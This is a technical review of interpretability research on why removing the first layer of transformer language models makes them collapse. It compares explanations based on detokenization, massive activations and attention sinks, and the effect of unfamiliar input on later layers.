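Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and found the feed-forward additions that carried the whole word. When they removed only those additions, in about 5 per cent of layers (one or two of the 32), the share of words they could read from the vector fell from 85 to 18 per cent. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen feed-forward additions, which had almost no effect.

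When Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked for the capital, the model answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly. Removing additions at random lowered this to 74 per cent, and removing the additions that carried the country's name lowered it to 41 per cent. So detokenization matters for these answers. But this drop is much smaller than the collapse of a model without layer 0, and the feed-forward steps take on this role only from around layer 3 or 4.

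Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, altered the vectors of all tokens before the current one in four 32-layer models. In one experiment, they replaced these vectors with random ones of the same length, which could reduce performance to chance in early layers but often did little harm in roughly the last third. In another, they froze the vectors at some layer, so that all later layers received them unchanged. On questions about capital cities, the models performed normally when they froze the vectors about halfway up, but Llama2-7B was close to chance when they did so before about layer 8. The vectors of earlier tokens therefore need several layers of processing after layer 0 before they are ready for use.

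They also replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France", taken from the same layer in a different prompt. The models then named Paris as the capital of Italy, unless the replacement was made in about the last third of the layers. These experiments confirm that later layers depend on the token vectors built in earlier layers. They don't show that layer 0 is special, because changes made well into the middle of the network also affect the output.

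For the same reason, the joining of word pieces is a poor explanation of why layer 0 is special. The joining takes place over several layers, but among the early layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, only layer 0 was catastrophic to skip. If the joining were essential, removing layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, which contains the subjoiner head, should be catastrophic too. Perhaps other heads can take over from it, but then the joining would be an even weaker explanation of why skipping layer 0 makes the model collapse.

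The number of affected positions supports the same conclusion. Kaplan and colleagues added vocabulary entries to Llama2-7B for multi-token words that it could already recognise, which shortened three test collections by 10.5 to 14.5 per cent. Each merged word saves at least one token, so such words end at no more than about one position in seven. The true share of positions that need joining is higher, because this count excludes names and some rarer words. Even so, most tokens in ordinary text are not the last piece of a longer word, yet predictions across the whole text become nearly flat when the first layer is missing. An error in one word can spread to later positions, but converting every token seems a better explanation than joining some of them.

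The strongest evidence for that conversion comes from an experiment on GPT-2 Small by McDougall and colleagues, which was roughly the reverse of skipping layer 0. They subtracted the raw token embedding after layer 0 had added its output. The average loss on 3,000 web documents was 3.044, compared with 3.047 for the intact model. The later layers therefore did marginally better without the raw embedding, which is nearly all they have to work with when the model skips layer 0.

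Other work on GPT-2 Small supports this view. When a later component uses the identity of the token at some position, it often depends more on the output of the first feed-forward step than on the embedding itself. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), which studies how the model continues sequences such as "1 2 3", also found this step highly important and suggests that it may act as a further embedding.

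The subtraction experiment kept everything that layer 0 adds, including the part from attention, so it doesn't show that layer 0 could be reduced to a lookup. A direct test would replace the layer's output with a table of one stored vector per token and leave the other layers unchanged. If the model still worked, the essential part of layer 0's computation would not depend on context.

McDougall and colleagues built the components of such a table. Their "effective embedding" is the output of the first feed-forward step with attention switched off, so it depends only on the current token. They used it to analyse a head in layer 10 that lowers the score of a predicted word if the word has already appeared in the text. When they kept only the part of the head's input that lay along the effective embedding of the earlier token, the head's attention to that token fell by a median of 0.09, from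 an average of 0.21. They then replaced the effective embedding with the result of running each token through all the layers below the head, letting it attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker. The median fall was then 0.06. The later layers therefore add more per-token information, and some of what the head responds to still comes from context. These figures come from the 5 per cent of cases in which the head was most useful, and they measure the attention of one head, not the quality of the model's predictions.

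A related design, *L³* (2026), puts large tables indexed by token inside the layers of new models. These models beat ordinary models that use the same amount of computation, so per-token lookups can be useful beyond the embedding. But the models learned to use the tables during training, so their success doesn't show what layer 0 does in a model trained without such tables.

The conversion may also matter less in Llama models. Kaplan and colleagues could identify split words in Llama2-7B by comparing vectors from around layer 15 with the *input* embedding table, so the embedding's coordinates were still meaningful halfway through the model. The model could also take a vector from layers 5 to 7 as input and run its early layers on it again. Neither result fits the idea that layer 0 translates between two incompatible coordinate systems. If Garcia is right that Llama-3.1-8B tolerates swapping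 its first two layers, then its layer 1 can also work on raw embeddings.

The phrase "token identity" is also misleading, because every token has its own row in the embedding table, so skipping layer 0 doesn't erase which tokens are in the text. It removes whatever layer 0 adds about them and changes the form in which later layers receive them. Lad and colleagues include both effects in their explanation, saying that without the first layer, the rest of the network lacks the immediate context and receives input outside its normal range. If a lookup table rescued the model, it would restore both, so we couldn't tell which of them mattered. If the table failed, the likely reason would be that layer 0's attention does something essential, such as helping to set up the attention sinks that later layers may rely on.

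## The view that early layers install attention sinks and massive activations

The early layers may also matter because one of them writes a very large vector at the first token, almost the same whatever the text, and attention in later layers works properly only if this vector is there. On this view, skipping that layer would disturb most later attention steps at every position.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the enormous values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. (They are a different team from the Sun and colleagues who skipped layers in Llama2-7B.) They count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values at each layer of this model, and at most four are massive. The massive ones are always in the same two dimensions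 of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama2-13B and GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token.

The largest activation in Llama2-7B averaged 2,557 over 100 long texts, with a standard deviation of 141, so it hardly depends on the text. These massive activations appear within a single layer, layer 1 in Llama2-7B and layer 3 in Llama2-13B, and stay nearly constant until they fade near the output.

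### From one early layer to the attention of later layers

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of the massive activation in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The model has no special start-of-text token, so it appears on whatever ordinary token comes first. The activation appeared at the same layer for questions, maths problems and open-ended text, and for inputs of about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens.

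Shi and colleagues give layer 7 as the emergence layer of Qwen3-4B, but don't make clear whether they count from 0 or 1. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts from 0 and locates the weights behind massive activations in nine models. Its layer number matches the one from Shi and colleagues for Phi-3-mini but is one lower for Mistral-7B, so the emergence layer of Qwen3-4B could be layer 6 or layer 7 counting from 0. Shi and colleagues also give layer 7 for Qwen3-8B, in which Garcia found that removing layer 6 did considerable damage.

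The first cause is the normalization before the feed-forward step. It divides each token's vector by its root mean square, which gives all the vectors the same length, and then multiplies each dimension by its own learned factor, which can make the lengths unequal again. For example, if the learned factors are 4 and 0.5, the vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) both have length 1.41 after the division, but lengths 5.66 and 0.71 after the multiplication. In the earlier layers of Qwen3-4B, normalization amplified the first token about as much as the others. At the emergence layer, the first token's vector came out much longer because more of it lay in the dimensions with large factors.

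The feed-forward step then magnifies the difference. Qwen and Llama models compute this step with three matrices, called gate, up and down. The gate and up matrices each turn the input into a longer list of numbers. The model passes the gate list through a non-linear function, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and uses the down matrix to bring the product back to the length of the residual stream. An input that is eight times larger can therefore give a product up to about 64 times larger. Shi and colleagues found that the amplification of the first token peaked at the emergence layer in all three matrices.

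They also removed each part in turn. Without the normalization, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward step, the first token still had somewhat raised values in the middle layers, but these faded with depth. So the feed-forward step contributes most to the massive activation, but it amplifies a difference that other parts of the network also help create.

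The vector then persists in the residual stream, because what later layers usually add is tiny compared with a value in the thousands. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector kept nearly the same direction through the following layers and across different inputs.

In each later layer, a head sets the attention weight by matching the current token's query to another token's key, then copies the other token's value in proportion to that weight. The normalization before attention rescales the vector, so a massive activation affects the key only by fixing the vector's direction. For example, in a vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama2-7B, one value might be 2,622, another 1,547 and the rest around 0.2. Dividing by the root mean square turns the two large values into about 55 and 33, and the rest into about 0.004. The key that a head computes from such a vector is almost the same in every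 text, so training can adjust the queries to match it.

In Llama2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that most scores between queries and keys were negative, while the scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. The softmax function turns this gap into a large share of the attention for those tokens. For example, if one token has a score of 2 and 100 others have a score of −3, that token gets about 60 per cent of the weight. In Llama2-7B, attention concentrated on the tokens with massive activations from layer 2 onwards, immediately after those activations appeared.

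A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head can't attend to nothing. But if the first token's value is close to zero, the head can put most of its weight there and add almost nothing to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes sinks in the middle layers as approximate "no-ops" for this reason.

Sun, Chen and colleagues describe the effect as adding a constant rather than adding nothing. They split a head's output at each token into the part copied from the sink tokens and the part copied from all others. In Llama2-7B, the part from the sink tokens was nearly identical at every position and very similar across texts. On either account, later layers need a token whose key and value don't depend on the text.

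Massive activations don't always fall on the first token. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that Mistral-7B puts its massive activation on the first full stop when the text has no start-of-text token. Adding that token at the beginning moves the massive activation there.

### Replacing massive activations with zero or with their average

To test whether the later layers depend on these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote them once, in the output of the emergence layer, and let the rest of the model run normally. They set the values to zero in one run and to their averages over 100 texts in the other.

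Setting two massive activations to zero in Llama2-13B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting four to zero in Llama2-7B raised it from 5.47 to a number too large for the computation to represent. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent in Llama2-7B and from 72 to 37.5 per cent in Llama2-13B. Three of these benchmarks offer two answers per question and two mostly offer four, so guessing would average about 40 per cent. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm.

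Replacing the massive activations with their averages also did no harm. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and 4.88, and accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. The model therefore needs the average size of these activations, but not their small variations from text to text.

This contrast affects how to interpret the layer-skipping experiments. Skipping an emergence layer removes its massive activation, just as zeroing does, so the model could collapse because it loses a few constants rather than any processing of the text. As with any zero ablation, though, part of the damage may come from giving the later layers unfamiliar input.

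Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the values in a different way and measured attention instead of predictions. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, they deleted only what the feed-forward step of layer 0 adds at the first token. The sink rate, which is the share of heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention on average, fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero at every depth. The first token's vector stayed at most twice as long as those of the other tokens. Normally it is at least 100 times as long, though the paper gives the ratio as 100 in one place and 1,000 in another.

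They also used an entropy measure to record how evenly the token vectors at a layer are spread over different directions. It stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits after the deletion, whereas in the intact model it drops to 0.02 bits. They proved that a sufficiently long first vector must cause such a drop. If the first token's vector has length 100 and each of 99 others has length 1, its squared length is 10,000 and theirs add up to 99, so one direction holds at least 99 per cent of the total. A single token can therefore make the middle layers look extremely uniform, even if the other tokens' vectors remain varied.

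The experiment shows that the sinks in Llama-3-8B depend on layer 0, but because all three measurements describe the inside of the model, it doesn't show how much worse the predictions become without the sinks. The paper reports similar results for other models, but in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B the massive activations build up in more than one stage. Deleting one stage only partly reduced the uniformity, and eliminating it required deleting every stage.

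Two other observations link massive activations to sinks. Across six models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the first token's vector lengthen and the sink rate rise at about the same depth, with a moderate correlation of 0.58 between their layer-to-layer changes. Both also appeared at around step 1,000 in saved versions of two Pythia models, which were trained for 143,000 steps. A common cause could produce this pattern, so the deletion is stronger evidence than the timing.

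### Removing the weights behind them

Massive activations come from an ordinary matrix calculation, so it's possible to find the weights responsible and remove them. Yu and colleagues did this in the original Llama-7B by removing a single weight, which they named a super weight. It is in the down matrix of layer 2, where it multiplies a very large input and writes the result to the dimension of the massive activation. Setting it to zero cut the massive activation by 75 per cent, raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211, and lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70 to 35 per cent. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by less than one point.

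Without the super weight, the model produced gibberish. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the altered model's top choice was "the", at 9 per cent. Removing the weight shifted predictions towards common tokens that fit almost anywhere. Over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose about fivefold and that of a comma about tenfold.

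Oh and colleagues intervened one step earlier in the calculation. They fed each model its start-of-text token, found the five largest entries in the product of the gate and up lists, and set to zero the five rows of each matrix that produced them. These rows hold about 0.0005 per cent of the parameters in Llama-3-8B. The paper numbers layers from 1, but the table below numbers them from 0.

| Model | Part set to zero | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, before and after | Benchmark accuracy, before and after |
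|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, Yu and colleagues | One weight, layer 2 | 5.67 → 1,211 | 70.1% → 35.1% (seven tests) |
| Llama-3-8B, Oh and colleagues | Five rows in each of two matrices, layer 1 | 5.75 → 105 | 73.0% → 39.4% (five tests) |
| Llama-3-70B, Oh and colleagues | The same, layer 3 | 2.68 → 11,136 | 80.1% → 38.9% (five tests) |
| Llama-3.1-405B, Oh and colleagues | The same, layer 5 | 1.41 → 1,786 | 81.3% → 38.1% (five tests) |

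On the five tests that Sun, Chen and colleagues used, all three Llama 3 models did no better than guessing. An instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B repeated the user's question instead of answering it.

The opposite experiment supports the view even better. Oh and colleagues kept the five rows in each matrix and set all the others to zero, which removes thousands of times more weights than zeroing the five. Llama-3-8B then had a perplexity of 10.2 on Wikipedia text and an average accuracy of 71.0 per cent, two points below the original. In Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping even a single row in each matrix brought accuracy close to normal. These models seem to need only the massive activation from that feed-forward step. Larger models need more rows. Llama-3-70B reached only 59.4 per cent with five rows and needed about 30 to keep its performance.

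Still, losing the massive activation explains only part of the damage. Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B, then restored the massive activation by hand at the layer where it first appears. They report recovering about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, but this figure is probably too high. On two of the seven benchmarks, the restored model's score matches the original to two decimal places, while on the other five it remains far below, which looks like a copying error. Without those two benchmarks, the recovery is about 31 per cent.

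Perplexity recovered even less, falling only from 1,211 to 721. Loss fell from 7.1 to 6.6, which reversed about a tenth of the damage, since the intact model's loss is 1.7. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the view, in which the rest of the network needs only one constant vector at the first token. A likely reason is that the super weight writes to the same dimension at every token, so removing it also changes the other tokens' vectors. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced massive activations with their averages, they left all other values unchanged, and their models worked normally.

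Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removals in five models, using Yu and colleagues' weight positions. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in every model. In OLMo-7B, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on school science questions, a less sensitive measure, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent.

Subramanian and colleagues instead removed the largest-magnitude weights from five other models and found no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because magnitude doesn't reliably identify them. Even in Llama-7B, the super weight isn't the largest weight. But the evidence that removing a single weight can be catastrophic comes from a limited set of models, most of them in the Llama family or built like it.

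Their results also cast doubt on the idea that a single layer is responsible. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weight positions produced the largest spikes. Nine positions did so for every passage, and they were spread over layers 1 to 12 of the model's 16. Yu and colleagues also list super weights in layers 1, 2, 7 and 24 of OLMo-7B.

### The emergence layer is usually not layer 0

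Yu and colleagues list super weights for nine models, and none of them is in layer 0. The earliest are in layer 1, and in Llama-30B the earliest are in layer 3. For Llama2-7B, this fits the skipping experiments in *Transformer Layers as Painters* fairly well, because the model has about two fragile layers at the start and its super weight is in layer 1. But something else must explain why layer 0 is fragile, unless layer 1 needs layer 0's output to produce the massive activation.

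Results on Llama-3-8B give some support to that possibility. Oh and colleagues trace its massive activation to layer 1, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented it by deleting an addition in layer 0. Both can be right if layer 1 amplifies something that layer 0 writes at the first token. Shi and colleagues put the emergence layer at 6 in the later Llama-3.1-8B and at 7 in its instruction-tuned version. Yu and colleagues found that instruction tuning did not move super weights, so such differences may come from teams using different thresholds for calling a value massive.

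If layer 1 relies on layer 0 in this way, swapping the two should disrupt the massive activation. In Garcia's small test, Llama-3.1-8B tolerated this swap, which is evidence against the dependence, at least in that version of the model.

Pythia fits the view less well than Llama does. In Pythia 410M, the first token's vector suddenly lengthens at layer 5 for every input, yet among Pythia's early layers, only layer 0 was catastrophic to skip. If later attention depended heavily on the massive activation, skipping the layer that writes it should also do great damage. Pythia builds up the activation in stages, which might explain the mismatch, since another layer could supply part of what the skipped layer would have written.

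### Models with weaker sinks, or none

A trained model can do slightly better when its sinks are weaker. Shi and colleagues' method, WeMask, takes the first token's input to the attention steps after the emergence layer and sets to zero the dimensions with the largest learned normalization factors. Masking a tenth of the dimensions in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B weakened the sink without eliminating it, and average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.9 per cent.

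The improvement is small, and it isn't as consistent as the paper suggests. Without further training, the method slightly lowered the scores of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all five benchmarks listed. The gain was larger on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, where Qwen3-4B's score rose from 66.2 to 74.0 with 70 per cent of the dimensions masked.

The effect depends strongly on which dimensions are masked. When Shi and colleagues masked the dimensions with the largest activations instead, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 86.7 to 29.1 per cent, near the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Masking random dimensions lowered it to 57.5 per cent. Masking all dimensions, so that the first token contributes nothing to later attention steps, cut the average over the five benchmarks to 37.9 per cent.

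However, when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B for a fairly short period with all of the first token's dimensions masked from the emergence layer onwards, the model regained most of the loss. Its average rose to 62.2 per cent, about two points below the model they fine-tuned normally. This is the best evidence that later layers rely on the vector because they were trained with it, rather than because the tasks require it. These are mostly multiple-choice tests, though, and on school maths problems the fully masked model still lagged behind, at 14.6 per cent compared with 20.3.

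Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value that didn't belong to any token, so the heads could attend to a constant without using the first token. This model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, did something similar on a larger scale. They multiplied each attention head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. When the gate's values are near zero, the head adds almost nothing regardless of its attention weights, so it no longer needs a sink for that purpose. They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model, each on 400 billion tokens. In the table, "largest activation" means the largest value in the residual stream, averaged over layers.

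| Version of the model | Largest activation | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Gate on each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Gate on each head's output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| Gate on the values, before attention mixes them | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |

The second row shows that a model can predict text well without sinks. The model's better perplexity may not come from the lack of sinks, because gates also make attention more expressive, and every gated version in the table improved on the original. The third row supports the idea that sinks let a head add nothing. This gate can't go below 0.5, so it can't switch a head off, and both the sinks and the massive activations returned almost in full.

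In the last row, gating the values removed nearly nine tenths of the largest activation, but the first token still received 29.7 per cent of the attention, down from 46.7 per cent. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations, although the view treats the two as one mechanism. The sink did weaken, so massive activations may still strengthen sinks where both exist. Shi and colleagues hold that sinks are a downstream consequence of the massive vector, but in Qwen3-4B they also saw a sink in the attention step of the emergence layer, which runs before the feed-forward step that writes the vector. They attribute this sink to a fixed direction already present in the residual stream.

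Adding gates to a model that has already learned to use sinks is less successful. When Shi and colleagues added them to Qwen3-4B during fine-tuning, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test was 49.5 per cent, compared with 53.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. Reliance on sinks also seems to make an ordinary model brittle. Qiu and colleagues changed how two trained models encode token positions so that the models could handle longer texts. On texts of about 32,000 tokens, the ordinary model's score then fell from 79.5 to 37.9, while the gated model's fell from 79.8 to 72.9. Qiu and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that the sinks couldn't adjust to the new encoding.

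So only some trained models need sinks, and a transformer can work without them. We can therefore test the view by skipping layer 0 in a model without sinks. If this does as much damage as it does in a model with sinks, losing the sinks can't be the main reason for the collapse. No such test on a gated model appears to have been published.

The nearest substitute is an experiment by Oh and colleagues on Google's Gemma-2 models, in which they found no attention sinks. These models normalize the output of every attention and feed-forward step before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how large any one addition can be. In the layer they identified using the start-of-text token, Oh and colleagues set the entire gate and up matrices to zero, so the feed-forward step added nothing at any position. Accuracy hardly changed, whereas zeroing just three rows of each matrix in Llama models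 noticeably reduced it.

The difference is what one would expect if that layer is fragile in Llama models because it helps create the massive activation. But Oh and colleagues removed only the layer's feed-forward step, not its attention, and they chose the layer by its response to the start-of-text token, so it may not be layer 0. Lad and colleagues did skip layer 0, but they did not test any version of Gemma.

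## The view that the collapse comes from unfamiliar input, not from lost work

Both explanations so far hold that an early layer supplies something the later layers need, either a converted form of each token or a large constant vector at the first token. A rival view is that the collapse happens because the later layers receive input unlike what they received in training. During training, layer 1 only receives vectors that already include layer 0's addition. When an experimenter skips layer 0, layer 1 receives a vector with the wrong size and direction, so its own addition is wrong too. Layer 2 then receives a vector with both errors, and the total error can grow from layer to layer until the prediction is nearly flat.

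On this view, skipping a layer does more damage than the loss of its computation alone would cause. A model could collapse without layer 0 even if layer 0 did something simple that a small correction could replace. Middle layers would be safe to skip because skipping one changes the next layer's input only slightly.

### Two kinds of damage in one number

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that removing part of a model can hurt it, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current text. Spoofing inserts misleading information through the value that replaces the removed part. This value can make the model treat the text as a different text. It can also contradict the rest of the vector, so that later layers produce activations that never occurred in training.

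Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, a well-calibrated classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If an experimenter instead replaces the component's value with the one it takes for the other label, the information about the true input is also lost, but the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

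Zero ablation mixes the damage from losing a layer's work with the damage from giving later layers unfamiliar input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary choice, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. For example, if a layer always adds between 99 and 101 in some dimension, only the variation within that range can carry information about the text, but skipping the layer shifts the value by about 100.

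Li and Janson replaced the output of each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward steps, comparing zero with other replacement values. The prompts described two people, one of whom gives something away, and the model had to name the other. Li and Janson measured damage as the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Method | What replaces the component's output | Average damage (nats) | Damage with the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median component) |
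|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resampling | Its output on another random prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean ablation | Its average output | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | Its output on the same prompt with other names | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | 0.0035 | 100% |

Gradient descent, starting from the average, found the best constant. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each at least as damaging as the best one. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing. For the median component, spoofing made up at least 89 per cent of the damage from zero ablation.

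The same share may not hold for layer 0. The measurements cover single heads and feed-forward steps on one type of sentence, and a constant fitted to that type can supply whatever its sentences have in common, such as the expectation of a name. Li and Janson also left each component's output at the first token unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the prompt. Skipping a whole layer removes that output too, including any massive activation, so it removes more constants than their version of zero ablation did.

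Zero ablation also overstated importance in a study that tried to reduce a model to the parts it needs for one task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* reports that the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation.

### Damage that missing work can't explain

Lad and colleagues found that swapping the first layer with the second was catastrophic, as skipping it was. In a swap, layer 0 still runs, one place late, and what it adds still reaches layer 2 and every layer after it. If the model collapsed only because it lacked layer 0's work, the swap should have done much less damage. This suggests that the collapse comes from the altered input that both layers receive.

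But a layer that runs on the wrong input may also fail to do its work. The feed-forward step of layer 0 behaves much like a lookup table, so altered input can retrieve the wrong entry. Unfamiliar input could therefore lead to the collapse by causing lost work, and a swap can't separate the two effects.

A clearer sign of unfamiliar input would be less damage after removing more layers, and Garcia's results for Qwen3-8B include such a case. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 12.09 for the intact model, 14.88 without layer 1 and 63.20 without layers 1 and 2, but only 25.60 without layers 1, 2 and 3. Removing layer 3 as well reversed more than half of the added loss. Layer 3 was apparently doing harm, most likely because layers 1 and 2 had not prepared its input. The test text was short, about 5,000 words, and layer 0 ran throughout, so this is evidence that the mechanism exists near the start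 of a network, but not that it explains the collapse when layer 0 is skipped.

The small models that Garcia trained from scratch provide a second sign. In these models, how much damage a swap does compared with a replacement depends on how far apart the layers are. The table gives the ratio of swap damage to replacement damage. Both models have 16 layers and 152 million parameters. One adds a learned position vector to each token at the input, as GPT-2 does. The other uses rotary encoding, which builds position into the attention step of every layer, as Pythia, Llama and Qwen models do.

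| Model | Neighbours | Two places apart | Three places apart | Four places apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, learned positions (median) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| Small model, rotary encoding (median) | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3-8B (mean) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.98 | – |

Swapping layers a and b runs b in a's position and a in b's position. Replacing a with b runs b in both positions. A ratio above 1 means that the model did better when b ran twice and a not at all than when a ran in the wrong place. The replacement score uses the worse result of replacing a with b or b with a, so a lenient comparison doesn't explain the high ratio. For layers three or four places apart in the small models, a misplaced layer was usually worse than a missing one.

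Elsewhere, Garcia gives somewhat lower ratios for Qwen3-8B (0.37, 0.79 and 0.96), but they also rise with distance. In that model, a swap was never clearly worse than a replacement at distances of up to three places.

### The layers that change the vector most

Lad and colleagues speculate that order matters at both ends of the network because the first and last layers make the largest changes. As support, they report that the output of the feed-forward step grew with depth and peaked in the final layers in all 11 models they examined. They also found that attention's output was largest relative to the feed-forward output in the first few layers. Neither measurement compares the size of a layer's output with the size of the vector it is added to, so the relative size of the change is still an inference.

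After normalization, a layer's input depends mainly on the residual stream's direction and hardly on its length, so the effect of skipping a layer depends on the size of its addition relative to the stream. Suppose the addition is at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 10 and the addition length 1, skipping the layer changes the direction by about 6 degrees. If the lengths are 1 and 5, the direction changes by about 79 degrees, and the next layer receives a vector almost unrelated to the usual one. Layer 0 adds to a stream that contains only the embedding, so its addition can easily be relatively large.

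The stream's length matters indirectly, because later layers compute their additions from normalized input, so these additions don't shrink when the stream does. If skipping layer 0 leaves a stream of length 2 instead of 10, a later perpendicular addition of length 1 changes its direction by about 27 degrees instead of 6. Each faulty addition then turns the stream more than it would in the intact model.

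Block Influence measures the change of direction directly, as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after a layer. Garcia computed it for the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the replacement scores. The two scores matched closely on the boundary layers, with a correlation of 0.96, but one or two extreme layers can produce almost all of a correlation that high. Among the removable middle layers, the rank correlation was only 0.14.

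A layer that only slightly changes the direction of the hidden state isn't necessarily safe to remove. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 2 had the lowest Block Influence, a measure of that change, but removing it raised perplexity by 24.1 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for layer 25. Removing layers 2, 3 and 5, which also scored as safe to remove, raised perplexity from 8.31 to 48.98.

A large change doesn't show which view is right either, because a layer that does important work may need to write a large vector. The two views lead to different predictions only when a large addition carries little information. Massive activations are one example, and models worked normally when researchers replaced them with their averages. This supports the unfamiliar-input view for a few values in an early layer, but layer 0's addition varies from token to token in a way that massive activations do not.

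### Why replacing and swapping disagree

In trained models, replacing a layer with its neighbour usually does more damage than swapping the two. For layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B, the score was 0.334 nats for replacement and 0.056 for a swap. Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers up to three places apart in this model. Eighteen pairs scored below 0.10 when swapped, and none did when one layer replaced the other.

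Replacing layer a with a copy of layer b changes the sum by roughly f_b − f_a, so the replacement does damage whenever the two layers add different things. By the swap formula, such layers can still be swapped safely as long as neither one's output depends much on the other's.

Garcia also measured how this gap develops during training, using saved versions of two 24-layer Pythia models. The gap is the replacement score minus the swap score, in nats. The table covers neighbouring pairs.

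| Model | Mean gap before training | Mean gap after 143,000 steps | Median gap after 143,000 steps | Largest gap after 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.035 | 0.263 | 0.148 | 1.96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.034 | 0.403 | 0.067 | 2.36 |

The gap didn't grow steadily during training. Among pairs up to three places apart in Pythia-1.4B, the mean gap was 0.026 before training, slightly below zero after 1,000 steps and 0.347 at the end. The gap was also uneven across the network. The larger model had a higher mean but a lower median, so a few pairs account for much of its gap. In both models, the largest gap was at a pair next to one end of the network.

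Rotary encoding doesn't seem to cause the gap in damage between swaps and replacements. When Garcia switched it off in Qwen3-8B, the predictions changed by 2.5 nats on average, but swaps still did much less damage. Over 12 pairs of neighbouring layers, the ratio of swap damage to replacement damage went from 0.30 to 0.26.

Garcia prefers the explanation that training makes each layer specialize for its depth. For neighbouring layers, this fits lost work better than unfamiliar input. A swap gives both layers input they never received in training, yet it does less harm than a replacement, which drops one layer's work. The gap between the two is largest near the boundary, so some lost work probably matters there too.

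No single test measures what a layer contributes, which supports the unfamiliar-input view. In GPT-2 Medium, skipping layer 5 did slightly less damage than running a copy of layer 4 in its place. Both changes lose layer 5's work, so the extra damage must come from what the second run of layer 4 adds. When Garcia averaged the weights of these two layers and used the result in both positions, the divergence was 1.85 nats, about 50 times the layers' replacement score.

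Garcia also suggests that replacement errors fade in GPT-2 but grow in Pythia, whose later layers are much more sensitive to their input. In Pythia-410M, most layers from 13 onwards can magnify a small change by a factor of between 2 and 12, whereas the factor is about 1 or less for most of the second half of GPT-2 Medium. But a factor below 1 doesn't guarantee that an error fades, because the error stays in the residual stream and the layer's response is added to it. With a factor of 0.75, an error of length 1 can leave the layer with any length from 0.25 to 1.75. Skipping layer 0 is catastrophic in both families, so the collapse doesn't depend on strong amplification in the later layers.

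### Corrections that could separate the two causes

To test this view directly, one can skip layer 0 and then repair only the form of the vector that layer 1 receives. Several corrections could do this, and each restores a different property of that vector.

- **Rescaling** gives the remaining vector its usual length. Normalization already removes most differences in length from a step's input, so the main effect would be to restore the balance between the stream and later additions. The direction would still be wrong.
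- **Mean replacement** adds layer 0's average output at every token. This restores the constant part of the addition but deletes everything specific to the token and its context.
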